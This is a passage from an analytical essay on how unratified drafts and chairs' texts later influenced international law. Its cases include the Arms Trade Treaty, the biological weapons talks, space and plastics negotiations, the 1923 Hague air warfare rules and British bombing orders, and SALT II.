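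The evidence that the conferences shaped the idea is stronger for preferential rights, because both the concept and its conditions came out of their debates. But preferential rights were the less durable of the two rules. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allowed states an economic zone of up to 200 miles in which they control fishing, so few still needed preferential rights beyond twelve miles.

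## Chairs' texts after a conference collapses

The drafts of 1874 and 1960 became law slowly, one through a conference 25 years later and the other through a court. A chair's text can become law faster, because it often has the form of a finished treaty and the same governments usually meet again soon. Since 2001, talks on biological weapons, arms exports, threats to satellites and plastic pollution have each collapsed and left a chair's text. The text on arms exports became a treaty within nine months. The other three had still not led to treaties by early December 2026.

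### Arms exports: adopted by vote

In July 2012 governments met in New York for four weeks to negotiate the first global treaty on the trade in conventional weapons. The conference worked by consensus. On 26 July, the day before it closed, its president, the Argentine diplomat Roberto García Moritán, issued a complete treaty text, *The draft of the Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2012). The next day the United States said it needed more time, and Russia and several other states agreed. The conference ended without adopting the draft or deciding what should follow.

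In November, the day after President Obama's re-election, the United States voted in a General Assembly committee to resume the talks. The full Assembly then called a final conference for March 2013 and told it to start from the draft of 26 July. The Assembly kept the consensus rule but asked the conference's new president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, to report back as soon as possible afterward, so supporters could take the text back to the Assembly if a state blocked it.

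Woolcott put a revised treaty to the conference on 27 March (United Nations, *Draft decision*, 2013). Iran, North Korea and Syria objected the next day. On 2 April the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and the treaty entered into force in December 2014.

Much of the 2012 draft survived, but the delegates changed several of its main clauses:

| Point | Draft of July 2012 | Treaty of April 2013 |
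|---|---|---|
| Reference to the UN Charter | The Charter "promotes" peace with the least diversion of resources to arms | Names Article 26 of the Charter, which "seeks to promote" it |
| When a state must refuse a transfer | If the transfer is "for the purpose of facilitating" genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes | If the state "has knowledge" that the arms "would be used" in such crimes |
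| Duties under other agreements | The treaty "shall not prejudice" them | The same, but only where they are "consistent with this Treaty" |
| Ratifications needed | 65 | 50 |

The change to the second clause matters most. Under the 2012 wording, an exporter broke the rule only if it meant to help commit the crime, an intent no government would admit. Under the treaty, an exporter breaks the rule if it knows the buyer will use the weapons to commit the crime. The delegates also added attacks on civilians to the list of crimes.

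The third clause drew criticism as soon as the draft appeared. Acheson (2012), in *Demanding more from an arms trade treaty*, called it one of the draft's "most egregious" loopholes, since a government might cite an existing supply agreement as a reason to keep shipping arms. The 2013 delegates kept the sentence but added a condition that narrows it. They also kept a related rule that nobody may cite the treaty as grounds for voiding a defence cooperation agreement. Campaigners and friendly governments had eight months to study a public draft and identify its worst passages, which probably helped them strengthen it. However, only one of the two changes follows from Acheson's complaint, and other delegations had objected to both clauses.

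The case fits the focal point theory well. The March 2013 conference lasted nine working days, which was too short to write a treaty from scratch. But there is little evidence that the draft made governments want a treaty. The Assembly had been voting for talks since 2006, and the main obstacle in 2012 disappeared when the United States changed its position after an election.

The vote also meant adopting the treaty without the support of Russia, China and India, which abstained. China joined in 2020, but Russia and India have not, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

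### Biological weapons: the mandate outlived the text

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors to check that states obey. In 1994 its parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate measures that might go into a binding instrument. The Convention's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), divides the group's work into two years of preliminary discussion and four years of negotiation on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair keeps updating as delegates propose changes.

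By 2001 that draft was full of square brackets around disputed wording. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a composite text of thirty articles, three annexes and nine appendices, in which he chose the compromises himself. States would declare certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and any party could ask for an investigation of a suspected breach. Supporters hoped this would make a government considering a secret programme less sure of hiding it, though they did not expect inspectors to find every one.

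The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July 2001. Within two days, speakers for more than fifty of the roughly 55 participating states had backed the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the United States rejected it. In a statement published by the State Department's International Information Programs, it described the approach as "not, in our view, capable of achieving the mandate" of strengthening confidence in compliance. It also feared that inspections would expose defence work and commercial secrets. Some critics of the text believe the talks would have failed anyway, because several other states were withholding agreement to win concessions that would have weakened the Convention. The supportive speeches in July don't settle whether those critics are right, since agreeing to work from a text is easier than accepting it.

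No supporter asked the General Assembly to adopt the composite text by vote, although Australia had done this with the nuclear test ban five years earlier. An inspection system would have been much less useful without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, and most of the text's European supporters were American allies.

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the Convention's five-yearly review conference broke up in disorder. A year later the parties settled for annual meetings to discuss chosen topics without negotiating. But they never revoked the group's 1994 mandate, so on paper it could still resume work. When they created a new working group in 2022, they wrote that it would not "supersede, supplant or change" that mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

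Most of the subjects survived too. The 1994 mandate covered definitions, confidence-building, compliance, and cooperation in peaceful biology, and all but definitions reappear among the seven topics of 2022. The chair's draft report of October 2025 would refer verification to another working group, which would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and investigations of alleged breaches. These measures closely resemble the main elements of the composite text.

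Even so, the resemblance is weak evidence that the composite text shaped the later drafting. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already combined declarations, inspections and investigations, and almost anyone designing an inspection system would arrive at something similar. Under the 2025 draft, the proposed group would also take into account "all documents agreed by the States Parties", which excludes the composite text because the parties never agreed to it. A looser phrase about "the work already done by States Parties" could let a delegate reintroduce the composite text, as could an invitation to decide which "measures previously identified" deserve another look.

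Participants' experience may have carried over more than the wording did. Borrie, who took part in the Ad Hoc Group as a New Zealand diplomat, returned to the question of inspections two decades later in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022). In December 2023 the secretariat briefed the new working group on the history of the earlier talks.

The new group also works by consensus, and it is close to its deadline. Its December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By the end of August 2026, the secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, formally or in informal consultations. That figure somewhat overstates their progress. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and no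 state has to keep to it if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, delegates declined in the formal meeting to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in private, and the chair asked what the private consultations were for.

Disagreements similar to those of 2001 continue. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Exporting and importing states remain divided over controls on biological materials and equipment, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports. On the last day in August, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

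The group's final scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Success there would not bring back inspections. Unless the parties called a special conference earlier, the verification group proposed in the October 2025 draft would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. A report in 2032 would come 31 years after the composite text, and the verification group would still only make recommendations.

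### Space: a summary of opinions

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable fragments in orbit. The following month the General Assembly, on a British initiative, set up a working group open to all states. The group's mandate, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR 2024), was to recommend possible norms, rules and principles of "responsible behaviours" and to say how they might contribute to binding instruments.

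Russia disliked that starting point because it regarded voluntary norms of behaviour as a distraction from the treaty against weapons in space that it had long promoted with China. In the summer of 2023 the chair, Hellmut Lagos of Chile, circulated a paper of possible elements for the final report. Russia and Iran each replied with a paper, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arms control, cites both in its account of the group.

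The last session, held mostly behind closed doors from 28 August to 1 September 2023, ended without agreement on recommendations. Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats* records that delegates also failed to adopt the routine procedural report, which only describes the meetings, and calls that failure unprecedented. Lagos, the chair, issued a summary in its place. According to a note at the head of the United Nations' *Chairperson's Summary* (2023), he wrote it on his sole authority and without prejudice to any state's position.

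The Arms Trade Treaty draft and the composite text both set out articles that governments could have signed. Lagos's summary instead reports opinions, opening with "Many States recalled" and a reference to a 1978 disarmament document. Later negotiators can draw ideas from such a paper, but they can't adopt it, and they would have to write rules from it before they could debate them.

Supporters used votes in the General Assembly to keep the subject under discussion. France told the Assembly's disarmament committee that a single state had blocked the report, and it supported a British proposal for a second group, according to the United Nations record of the debate. The French delegate also thought the first group had identified many elements for future binding instruments. The Assembly approved both the British group and a rival group, sponsored by Russia, that was to work on a treaty. At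 the end of 2024 it merged the two into one working group, which is to run until 2028 and deal with both binding rules and voluntary norms.

So the later group took over the subject of responsible behaviour, which Russia had resisted in 2023, but only in combination with the treaty that Russia wanted. There is little sign that delegates have used Lagos's summary as a draft. They also had a competing document, a report that a separate group of experts from 25 governments, working on binding rules, adopted by consensus in August 2024. A later negotiator would probably rather start from that report, because Russia and the United States had both accepted it.

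The most concrete change in what states promise about space began with an American pledge, not with the chair's summary. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The working group first met that May, and its chair issued the summary sixteen months later. Other governments followed the United States, and more than thirty have now made the pledge. Germany did so during the group's second session, in September 2022. That December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9.

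The Assembly had created the group before the American pledge, so Washington may have timed its announcement to influence the discussion. The meetings also gave other governments an occasion to join. The record does not support any stronger claim about the group's effect. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and of those four only the United States, which last did so in 2008, has made the pledge. Nearly all the other signatories promised not to do something they had never been able to do.

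### Plastics: the weaker draft comes back

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly opened talks on a binding treaty to end plastic pollution and gave them until the end of 2024. The main dispute is over plastic production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address its growth, while Saudi Arabia, other oil producers and, more recently, the United States want it to focus on waste.

The session meant to finish the plastics treaty ended in Busan, South Korea, on 1 December 2024 without an agreement. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, left a draft that did not settle the dispute over production. It offered a choice between no article on production and one that provided for a global reduction target. Delegates took this draft to Geneva in August 2025 and divided it among small groups. After three days, the secretariat combined the results in UNEP's *Assembled text* (2025), which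 was full of brackets.

On 13 August, with a day left, Vayas issued a shorter draft of his own. It did not limit production or address the chemicals in plastic products (Newsday, 2025). IUCN's *Global Plastics Treaty talks hit setback* (2025) complained that the draft had turned the basis of the talks "upside down". IUCN, a union of governments and conservation groups, accepted that a chair may propose new text but argued that he must stay within the 2022 mandate. Vayas revised the draft once more, but the session ended without agreement.

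Neither of his texts kept its formal standing. IISD's *Plastic Pollution INC Chair Shares Roadmap for Committee's Work* reports that in early 2026 his successor, Julio Cordano of Chile, told delegates that the committee had no single draft to work on. In August Cordano published an "aid to negotiations", describing it as an informal reference document and not a negotiated text. The marine biologist Richard Thompson found it extremely similar to the draft that countries had rejected a year earlier, according to Premium Beauty News (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New Global Plastics Treaty ‘Aid To Negotiations’ risks watering down ambition* made much the same objection.

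A revised version followed at the end of November 2026. Under its scope clause, quoted in Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, the treaty would not apply to "[levels of] production of [monomers and] plastic polymers in primary forms". The brackets leave open whether the treaty would exclude only limits on the amount of plastic or production as a whole. Many governments had wanted a separate article on chemicals of concern, but the revision includes them only as one bracketed test for identifying problematic products. It does add detail, also in brackets, on a fund to pay for the treaty.

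Cordano told the Associated Press that he had written the document to bring everyone together and that delegates could change it (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*). Environmental groups see it as a concession to the oil producers. Both may be right, because under the consensus rule a chair would naturally start from the last draft softened to suit the firmest objectors. The 2025 and 2026 texts may therefore be alike because the objections were the same, not because the later one was copied from the earlier. Either way, the content that persisted was what about 100 countries had opposed.

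In October 2026, Cordano said he thought a deal was possible when talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

### When a vote can replace consensus

The supporters of the arms treaty had a complete text, a body that could adopt it by majority, and a date for that body to receive a report on the conference. The prospect of a majority vote probably affected the March 2013 conference even before the vote took place. A government that disliked the treaty knew that blocking it would win only a few days' delay, so it had good reason to bargain for better wording and then abstain. Objectors have less reason to bargain when they expect no vote elsewhere if consensus fails, as in the Geneva talks on a rolling text about autonomous weapons.

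But the possibility of a vote can't explain everything. In 2001, supporters of the biological weapons protocol could also have gone to the General Assembly, with a finished text and a large majority. They lacked the support of the United States, whose laboratories mattered most. Leaving out Iran, North Korea and Syria did little to undermine the purpose of the arms treaty. If the United States had still opposed the arms treaty in March 2013, its allies might have hesitated then too.

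Governments can vote to restart talks more easily than they can vote for a treaty, because restarting talks commits them only to more meetings. The Assembly voted to restart talks on space in 2023, and Russia could not prevent it. Such votes keep a subject under discussion, which preserves the jobs and expertise of the people who follow it, but they do nothing to settle what a treaty should say.

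The plastics talks fall between these cases. The negotiating committee's draft rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on substance once efforts at consensus have failed. Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others disputed that rule in 2023, and the committee has worked around the dispute ever since. It voted in February 2026, but only to choose its chair. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, 155 members took part in the secret ballot, and a candidate needed 78 votes to win.

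If the same 155 members voted on a treaty, a two-thirds majority would take 104 votes. About 100 countries want the treaty to address production, and some of them might not vote for a binding cap over the objections of the United States. So even a committee that accepted voting could well fail to adopt production limits, though it might pass a treaty on waste that the oil producers would have accepted anyway. The hundred's remaining option would be a treaty among themselves. Campaigners have begun to discuss such routes, and the Environmental Investigation Agency (2026) published a briefing on alternative pathways in April. That treaty could limit production, but most of the largest producers would be outside it, and its members would have to decide whether to restrict trade in plastic with them.

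## Military manuals and orders: naval and air war, 1909 to 1945

Unratified rules can still reach armed forces through standing orders. In 1914 Britain told its navy to follow a modified version of an unratified code of sea warfare. In 1939 it gave its bomber crews orders that resembled a draft code of air warfare that no government had adopted. Britain dropped the naval code after less than two years and relaxed the bombing orders after just over nine months.

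### The Declaration of London at sea

Ten naval powers negotiated the Declaration of London in the winter of 1908–09. Under it, a warship could seize absolute contraband, such as guns, on its way to enemy territory. It could seize conditional contraband, such as food and fuel, only if the cargo was going to the enemy's forces or government, and not if the ship was due to unload it in a neutral port. Goods on a free list, including cotton, rubber and metal ores, were not contraband. These rules suited neutral traders and hampered any navy that planned to cut off an enemy's imports. In 1911 the House of Lords rejected the bill on which British ratification depended.

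When war broke out in August 1914, the neutral United States asked all the belligerents to apply the Declaration. Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed to do so if their enemies did the same. Britain adopted it on 20 August, but with changes. The most important let British ships seize food or fuel meant for the German forces even if it was bound for a neutral port such as Rotterdam. By the end of August 1915 the government had also declared rubber, iron ore and cotton to be contraband, although all three were on the Declaration's free list. In July 1916 it abandoned the Declaration altogether.

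The text reached the fleet quickly but did little to restrict the navy. Ministers mainly wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, and they rewrote the clauses that would have weakened the blockade.

### From undefended towns to military objectives

Air war had no comparable code in 1914. The Hague regulations on land war, as revised in 1907, prohibited the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns, and the delegates added those three words with aircraft in mind. Whether a town is defended is a workable test for an army, which can march into an undefended town without shelling it. The test suits air war poorly, because an air force can't occupy a town, and a city far behind the front might have a dozen arms factories and no defences, or an anti-aircraft battery and nothing else of military value.

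On 13 June 1917 German aircraft aiming at the London docks hit a school and killed or injured 120 children. In 1918 the War Office advised the British cabinet that both sides were unsure what counted as defence, according to Gray's *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*. Gray, a retired Royal Air Force officer, wrote the article to defend the wartime bombing of Germany, but he worked from the Air Ministry's files and quotes them at length.

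The Washington Conference of 1921–22 decided that a ban on military aircraft was impractical and asked a Commission of Jurists to study the law instead. Lawyers from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923, with military officers as advisers. John Bassett Moore, an American, chaired the commission.

The result, the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), has a second part on air warfare. Its bombing articles dropped the question of whether a town was defended and asked what the bomb was aimed at. Under Article 24 an attack was lawful only against a "military objective", an object whose destruction would bring the attacker a clear military advantage. A fixed list followed:

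- military forces, works, establishments and depots
- factories that were "important and well-known centres" for making arms or military supplies
- lines of communication or transport in military use

Under the article, an air force could bomb a town near the land battle if the troops gathered there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Anywhere else, it had to abstain if it could not hit the objective without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Article 22 separately prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians.

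The final text was a compromise. *Rules of Warfare for Aircraft as Proposed by the War Department*, the US draft of November 1922 that Wainwright (1922) sent to the State Department, listed many more targets, including steel mills, gas works, power plants and the building where the enemy's legislature met. It would also have allowed bombing of almost everything within artillery range of the front, and of railways and roads up to a hundred miles behind enemy lines. It required attackers only to take "due care". The Dutch and Japanese delegates wanted to prohibit all bombing of towns away from the battlefield. The final text shortened the American list and replaced due care with a duty to abstain, but it still allowed attacks on arms factories deep inside a country.

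### Why no government adopted the rules

The commission approved its rules unanimously on 19 February 1923, but its task was only to report to the six governments. The governments never held the further conference needed to produce a treaty, so there was nothing to ratify.

In April 1930 an MP asked what Britain had done to ratify the rules. Frederick Montague, the under-secretary for air, replied that it had not been possible to get "the agreement of all the Powers concerned", and that the government had therefore taken no steps (Hansard 1930). He didn't mention Britain's own opposition, but Gray names Britain, France and the Netherlands as the governments most opposed to adoption. Gray thinks states did not want to restrict a largely untested weapon that clearly had great potential. The Dutch may have had the opposite objection, since their delegates had asked for stricter rules.

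### From The Hague to the Air Ministry

British manuals contained almost nothing of the draft Hague rules on air warfare. The RAF's first operations manual dates from 1922, before the jurists had finished drafting the rules. The RAF's manual of air force law had no chapter on air warfare in either 1933 or 1939.

The rules reached the Air Ministry through J. M. Spaight, a civil servant who had been on the British delegation at The Hague. His book *Air Power and War Rights* (1924) set out the rules, explained how to interpret them, and listed First World War raids that they would have prohibited. The RAF recommended the book to officers applying to its staff college. In 1932, when Spaight was the ministry's director of accounts, its staff drew heavily on the book in drafting amendments to the rules. Charles Portal, one of the officers who signed papers in the file on those amendments, became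 head of Bomber Command in April 1940 and head of the RAF that October, and so led the force as it turned to bombing whole cities.

"The cities will be bombed, whatever rule is laid down," Spaight wrote, and he advised lawyers to regulate such attacks instead of prohibiting them. The files show that senior airmen thought seriously about the law, as Gray argues, but this doesn't establish that they intended to obey it.

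The Air Ministry also used the idea of regulated bombing to argue against stronger proposals. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932–33, the Foreign Office suggested prohibiting the bombing of any other sovereign state. Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister, wanted to abolish military aviation entirely. The Air Ministry replied that a complete ban would collapse as soon as war began and leave no rules in place. It proposed instead a strict convention on when bombing was acceptable, and Spaight supplied notes on what the jurists had discussed in 1923. The ministry also wanted to go on bombing in Iraq, Aden and India, where the RAF policed territory from the air. Its 1922 manual had a separate chapter on war against "an uncivilised enemy".

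This looks like a weak text used to block a strong one. But the ban had little chance anyway, because France rejected abolishing air forces and Germany walked out in October 1933.

### The three principles of 1938

In March 1938 bombers repeatedly attacked Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War, while Japanese aircraft were bombing Chinese cities. On 21 June the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that there was no generally accepted code of air warfare, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Prime Minister on Policy*. He offered three principles instead. It was illegal to bomb civilians "as such" (quoted from the speech in Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention*). Targets had to be legitimate military objectives that the crew could identify, and crews had to take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby.

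Gray states in an endnote that these principles came from the 1923 Hague draft, and the term "military objective" suggests that they did. Chamberlain, however, presented them as rules of land and sea warfare that applied equally to the air. A 1907 treaty on naval bombardment had already let warships shell military works, arms depots and certain factories in undefended ports, so he and the Hague jurists may have shared an older source.

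That September a British delegate took the principles to the League of Nations. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938) said they had "little more than a melancholy academic interest", since such an agreement had value only if governments could carry it out and trusted each other to do so. The Assembly adopted them on 30 September, the day of the Munich agreement, as "a necessary basis for any subsequent regulations". New Zealand's official account, on Papers Past, records that Poland and Hungary abstained only on an accompanying recommendation about Spain and China. Forty-nine states were represented. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft were doing most of the bombing, had left the League or given notice that they would.

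The preamble is relevant to whether a custom was forming because in it the Assembly declared that existing international law already condemned the bombing of civilians, and that only detailed rules for air warfare were missing. In January 1939 the League's Council, which had no means of punishing anyone, used the new wording to condemn attacks in Spain that had hit civilians "either intentionally or negligently", according to a press report in Papers Past.

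The subsequent regulations never came. When an MP asked in March 1939 when the resolution would take effect, a minister answered that practical steps were "under consideration" (Hansard). On 1 August he told another MP that no further initiative would serve a useful purpose (Hansard).

### The orders of August 1939

On 30 August 1938 the head of Bomber Command pointed out that some bombs aimed at German aircraft factories would land outside them and cause serious civilian casualties. The Air Council, the RAF's governing board, replied two weeks later that in the opening stages of a war he must attack only objectives that were "manifestly and unmistakably military". It wanted to keep the sympathy of neutral countries and to give Germany no pretext for retaliation. The chief of the air staff, Cyril Newall, did not expect these limits to last long, but thought Britain could not be the first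 "to take the gloves off".

On 22 August 1939 the Air Council issued full instructions to its commanders at home and overseas. The text that the British government sent to Washington on 12 September can be set beside the two earlier documents:

| Point | Hague draft, 1923 | League resolution, 1938 | British instructions, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing civilians | Prohibited if the purpose is to terrorize or injure them | "Intentional bombing" is illegal | "Any bombardment of civilian populations is illegal" |
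| Lawful targets | A fixed list of military objectives | "Legitimate military objectives" that crews can identify, with no list | A fixed list of "purely military objectives" that crews can identify |
| Arms factories | On the list if important and well known | Not mentioned | Not to be attacked |
| A military target among civilians | Away from the front, abstain if the bombing would be indiscriminate | Do not bomb civilians "through negligence" | The same, and attack only with a reasonable expectation of confining the damage to the target |

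The duty to identify the target and the word "negligence" appear in the League's 1938 principles and the 1939 orders but not in the bombing articles of the 1923 Hague draft. The orders therefore come most directly from the League's principles, which Britain had proposed, and only more distantly from the Hague draft.

Chamberlain's demand for reasonable care was weaker than the jurists' duty to abstain, but the 1939 text came close to restoring that duty. Under that text, it was clearly illegal to bomb a populated area "in the hope of hitting a legitimate target" that the crew could not locate precisely. Commanders also had to weigh the risk to civilians against the target's importance, even when it was unquestionably military.

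The instructions also described the bombing of civilians as illegal, but presented the short list of targets as policy. They said the list restricted commanders more than "a reasonable interpretation of existing international law" required, and that the government had chosen it because it might be expedient at the outset of a war. On this evidence, Britain accepted the general principles as binding custom but kept the freedom to drop the list.

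The list also suited a weak air force. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, describes Bomber Command as initially "weak and ineffective". On 1 September 1939 defence planners agreed that if Germany limited itself to military targets, the RAF would attack warships, drop leaflets and conserve its strength. Britain therefore gave up little by its restraint and had good reason to fear a bombing contest it expected to lose.

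### How the limits fell away

On 3 September 1939 Britain and France publicly promised to bomb only strictly military objectives, and reserved the right to act as they saw fit if the enemy did not do the same. Four days later the Air Ministry's director of plans reviewed German bombing in Poland and concluded that Germany had set a precedent for unrestricted attack. In October Newall told his commander in France that the instructions no longer bound Britain and that only expediency mattered. Chamberlain's government nevertheless kept the limits in place over the winter.

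The limits gave way in stages after Germany invaded the Low Countries and Churchill replaced Chamberlain in May 1940. Webster and Frankland date the start of the strategic air offensive to that month. Gray traces the orders that followed:

- 4 June 1940: commanders were to interpret "military" in its broadest sense. Indiscriminate bombing remained contrary to policy.
- 30 October 1940: after the German raids on London, the Air Ministry ordered attacks to cause "heavy material destruction in large towns".
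- 9 July 1941: a directive named civilian morale as one of Germany's two weakest points, and listed congested industrial towns as targets for moonless nights.
- 14 February 1942: the Air Ministry authorised Bomber Command to operate "without restriction" and made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, its main target.

Several pressures contributed to Britain's loosening of its limits on bombing. Bombers suffered heavy losses, and at night their crews seldom found anything smaller than a city. After the fall of France, Britain had no other way to strike at Germany, and from June 1941 it also wanted to help the Soviet Union. None of these pressures depended on the legal status of the 1923 draft. But the legal form of the limits did matter, because an air staff can widen a standing order by telegram, while a state usually has to give formal notice to leave a treaty.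 A defence ministry could widen a present-day directive on military AI as easily as an air staff could widen a standing order.

Area bombing clearly broke Article 24, which prohibited attacks on distant targets that aircraft could not hit without bombing indiscriminately. Whether it also broke Article 22 depended on its purpose, which ministers described carefully. In 1943 Archibald Sinclair, the air secretary, assured Parliament that the RAF still aimed at targets of military importance. Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command shortly after the directive of February 1942, thought this unfair to his crews. He told the Air Ministry that the devastation of cities was "in fact produced deliberately" and was not a regrettable side effect. In 1945, after the bombing of Dresden, Churchill wrote a minute about bombing cities "simply for the sake of increasing terror, though under other pretexts".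 He withdrew it after the air staff protested.

British ministers thus kept speaking as though the ban on terror bombing applied to them after their air force had stopped observing the limits on targets. They may have accepted the ban as law, but it is equally possible that they feared public protest, which is the reason the Air Ministry's senior civil servant gave Harris.

### Would a treaty have held?

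The declaration of 3 September 1939 allows a rough comparison, because Britain and France also promised in it to observe two binding instruments, both of which Germany had joined. A 1936 protocol required submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons.

The submarine rules broke down about as fast as the bombing limits. German submarines were soon sinking merchant ships without warning, Britain ordered its submarines to do the same in the waters off Denmark in May 1940, and the United States adopted the practice in the Pacific on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The ban on gas held between Germany and the Western Allies, but each side had large stocks and feared retaliation. Ratifying the Hague rules might therefore have made little difference to the bombing. Three cases are too few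 to settle the question, and air forces had a stronger reason to bomb cities than armies had to use gas.

Whether a rule was legally binding did matter at the trials after the war. The Nuremberg prosecutors charged the German admirals Karl Dönitz and Erich Raeder with breaking the submarine rules. The judges found that both men had broken them but did not base either sentence on this, partly because Britain and the United States had fought the same way. Neither the Nuremberg nor the Tokyo trials examined the legality of air bombardment, as Mateusz Piątkowski notes in the Lieber Institute's *Air Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The Allies had little wish to raise the subject after bombing so many cities themselves, and a prosecutor would have had only general custom and an unsigned draft to rely on.

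Survivors of the atomic bombs sued the Japanese government, and in 1963 the Tokyo District Court relied partly on the 1923 draft rules in finding that the attacks had been illegal. It awarded no damages. The court accepted that the rules were not binding but treated them as authoritative evidence of the law.

### The military objective becomes law in 1977

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 used the term "military objectives" without defining it. In 1956 the Red Cross drafted rules to protect civilians from bombing, but governments declined to adopt these too. A binding definition came only in 1977, with Additional Protocol I to the Conventions. The protocol now has more than 170 parties.

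Article 52 of the Protocol limits attacks to objects that make "an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction offers "a definite military advantage". English versions of the 1923 draft have "distinct" or "obvious" where the Protocol has "definite". Article 51 prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, much as Article 22 of the draft did. Article 51 also prohibits an attacker from treating several separate military objectives in a city as a single target, which rules out area bombing.

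The 1923 draft listed the permitted targets, but under the Protocol an object's protection depends on what it contributes to the fighting at the time, so a bridge or a school can gain or lose protection as its use changes. The Protocol also drops the draft's distinction between towns near the front and towns far from it, and applies one rule on civilian losses everywhere.

The similarity between the 1923 Hague rules and the 1977 Protocol is strong evidence that the Protocol drew on the earlier text, but the wording took 54 years to reach a treaty, more than twice as long as the Brussels articles of 1874. By 1977, delegates also had the bombing of the Second World War and Vietnam to react to. The Hague jurists supplied a way to frame the rule, but those wars did more to make governments want one. Even then, some leading air powers held back. Britain did not ratify the Protocol until 1998,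 and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

### Limit or licence?

Lawyers and historians disagree about what the 1923 rules achieved. In *Air Warfare and International Humanitarian Law*, Piątkowski (2025) uses military manuals, diplomatic correspondence and the official positions of countries including Poland, Italy and Japan to examine whether the rules had become customary law by 1939. He allows that the extent to which they had is open to debate, but concludes that any legal limits on air operations collapsed under the pressure of total war, first in the German campaigns of 1939–41 and then in the Allied ones from 1942.

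A harsher reading, which goes back to the 1920s, is that the rules helped air forces justify bombing. Elbridge Colby, an American army officer, pointed out in 1925 that the draft required crews to aim at military objectives but not to hit them. He expected commanders to talk only of military objectives while welcoming any damage to the enemy's workforce and morale. The lawyer Paul Whitcomb Williams thought the rules "worse than useless", because they gave a cover of legality to attacks a government might otherwise hesitate to make. The discussion also took European wars as its model and included little about the people Britain was bombing in Iraq while the jurists met.

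Sinclair's answers to Parliament in 1943 closely match what Colby predicted. But if the rules had mainly given states permission to bomb, Britain and France would have had little reason to resist them. Both governments evidently thought the duty to abstain would constrain them, and the directives of 1941 and 1942 were incompatible with it.

Others credit the draft with founding modern targeting law. The Red Cross introduction to the Commission of Jurists' text quotes a leading treatise that calls the draft "an authoritative attempt" to state the law. The introduction adds that the draft largely matches custom and the principles behind the treaties on land and sea war. Piątkowski calls the move to military objectives undeniable progress. He is describing legal ideas, so this is compatible with his view of what happened in the war.

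Military opinion at the time was less enthusiastic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *air bombardment regulation* (1934) presented the unratified rules as the best thinking so far on what a convention might contain. In 1949 Major William Downey, the US Army's chief international lawyer, told the American Society of International Law that whoever first drafted an acceptable code for air warfare would be "the Francis Lieber of the 20th Century", implying that no one had yet done so.

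## Restraint without obligation: missiles, mines and cluster munitions

Britain dropped its bombing limits within a year of going to war. Restraint in peacetime can last longer, and outsiders can check it by looking at what governments build, keep and export. The United States observed an unratified nuclear treaty for several years. Twenty-five states adopted limits on anti-vehicle mines after talks on a binding protocol failed. Most European states gave up cluster munitions under a treaty that the United States refused to join.

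### SALT II: ceilings above existing forces

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and neither country ratified the treaty. Ronald Reagan called it "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign (Los Angeles Times, 1986), but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Moscow again agreed to abide by it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

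Guzman and Meyer point out that any legal duty that came with Carter's signature ended in 1982, when the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not seek ratification. After that, the limits rested on each side's promise to observe them as long as the other did.

The treaty capped the total number of long-range launchers (missile silos, submarine tubes and heavy bombers) and set lower caps on missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target.

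| Ceiling | American forces in 1979 | Soviet forces in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers: 2,400, falling to 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
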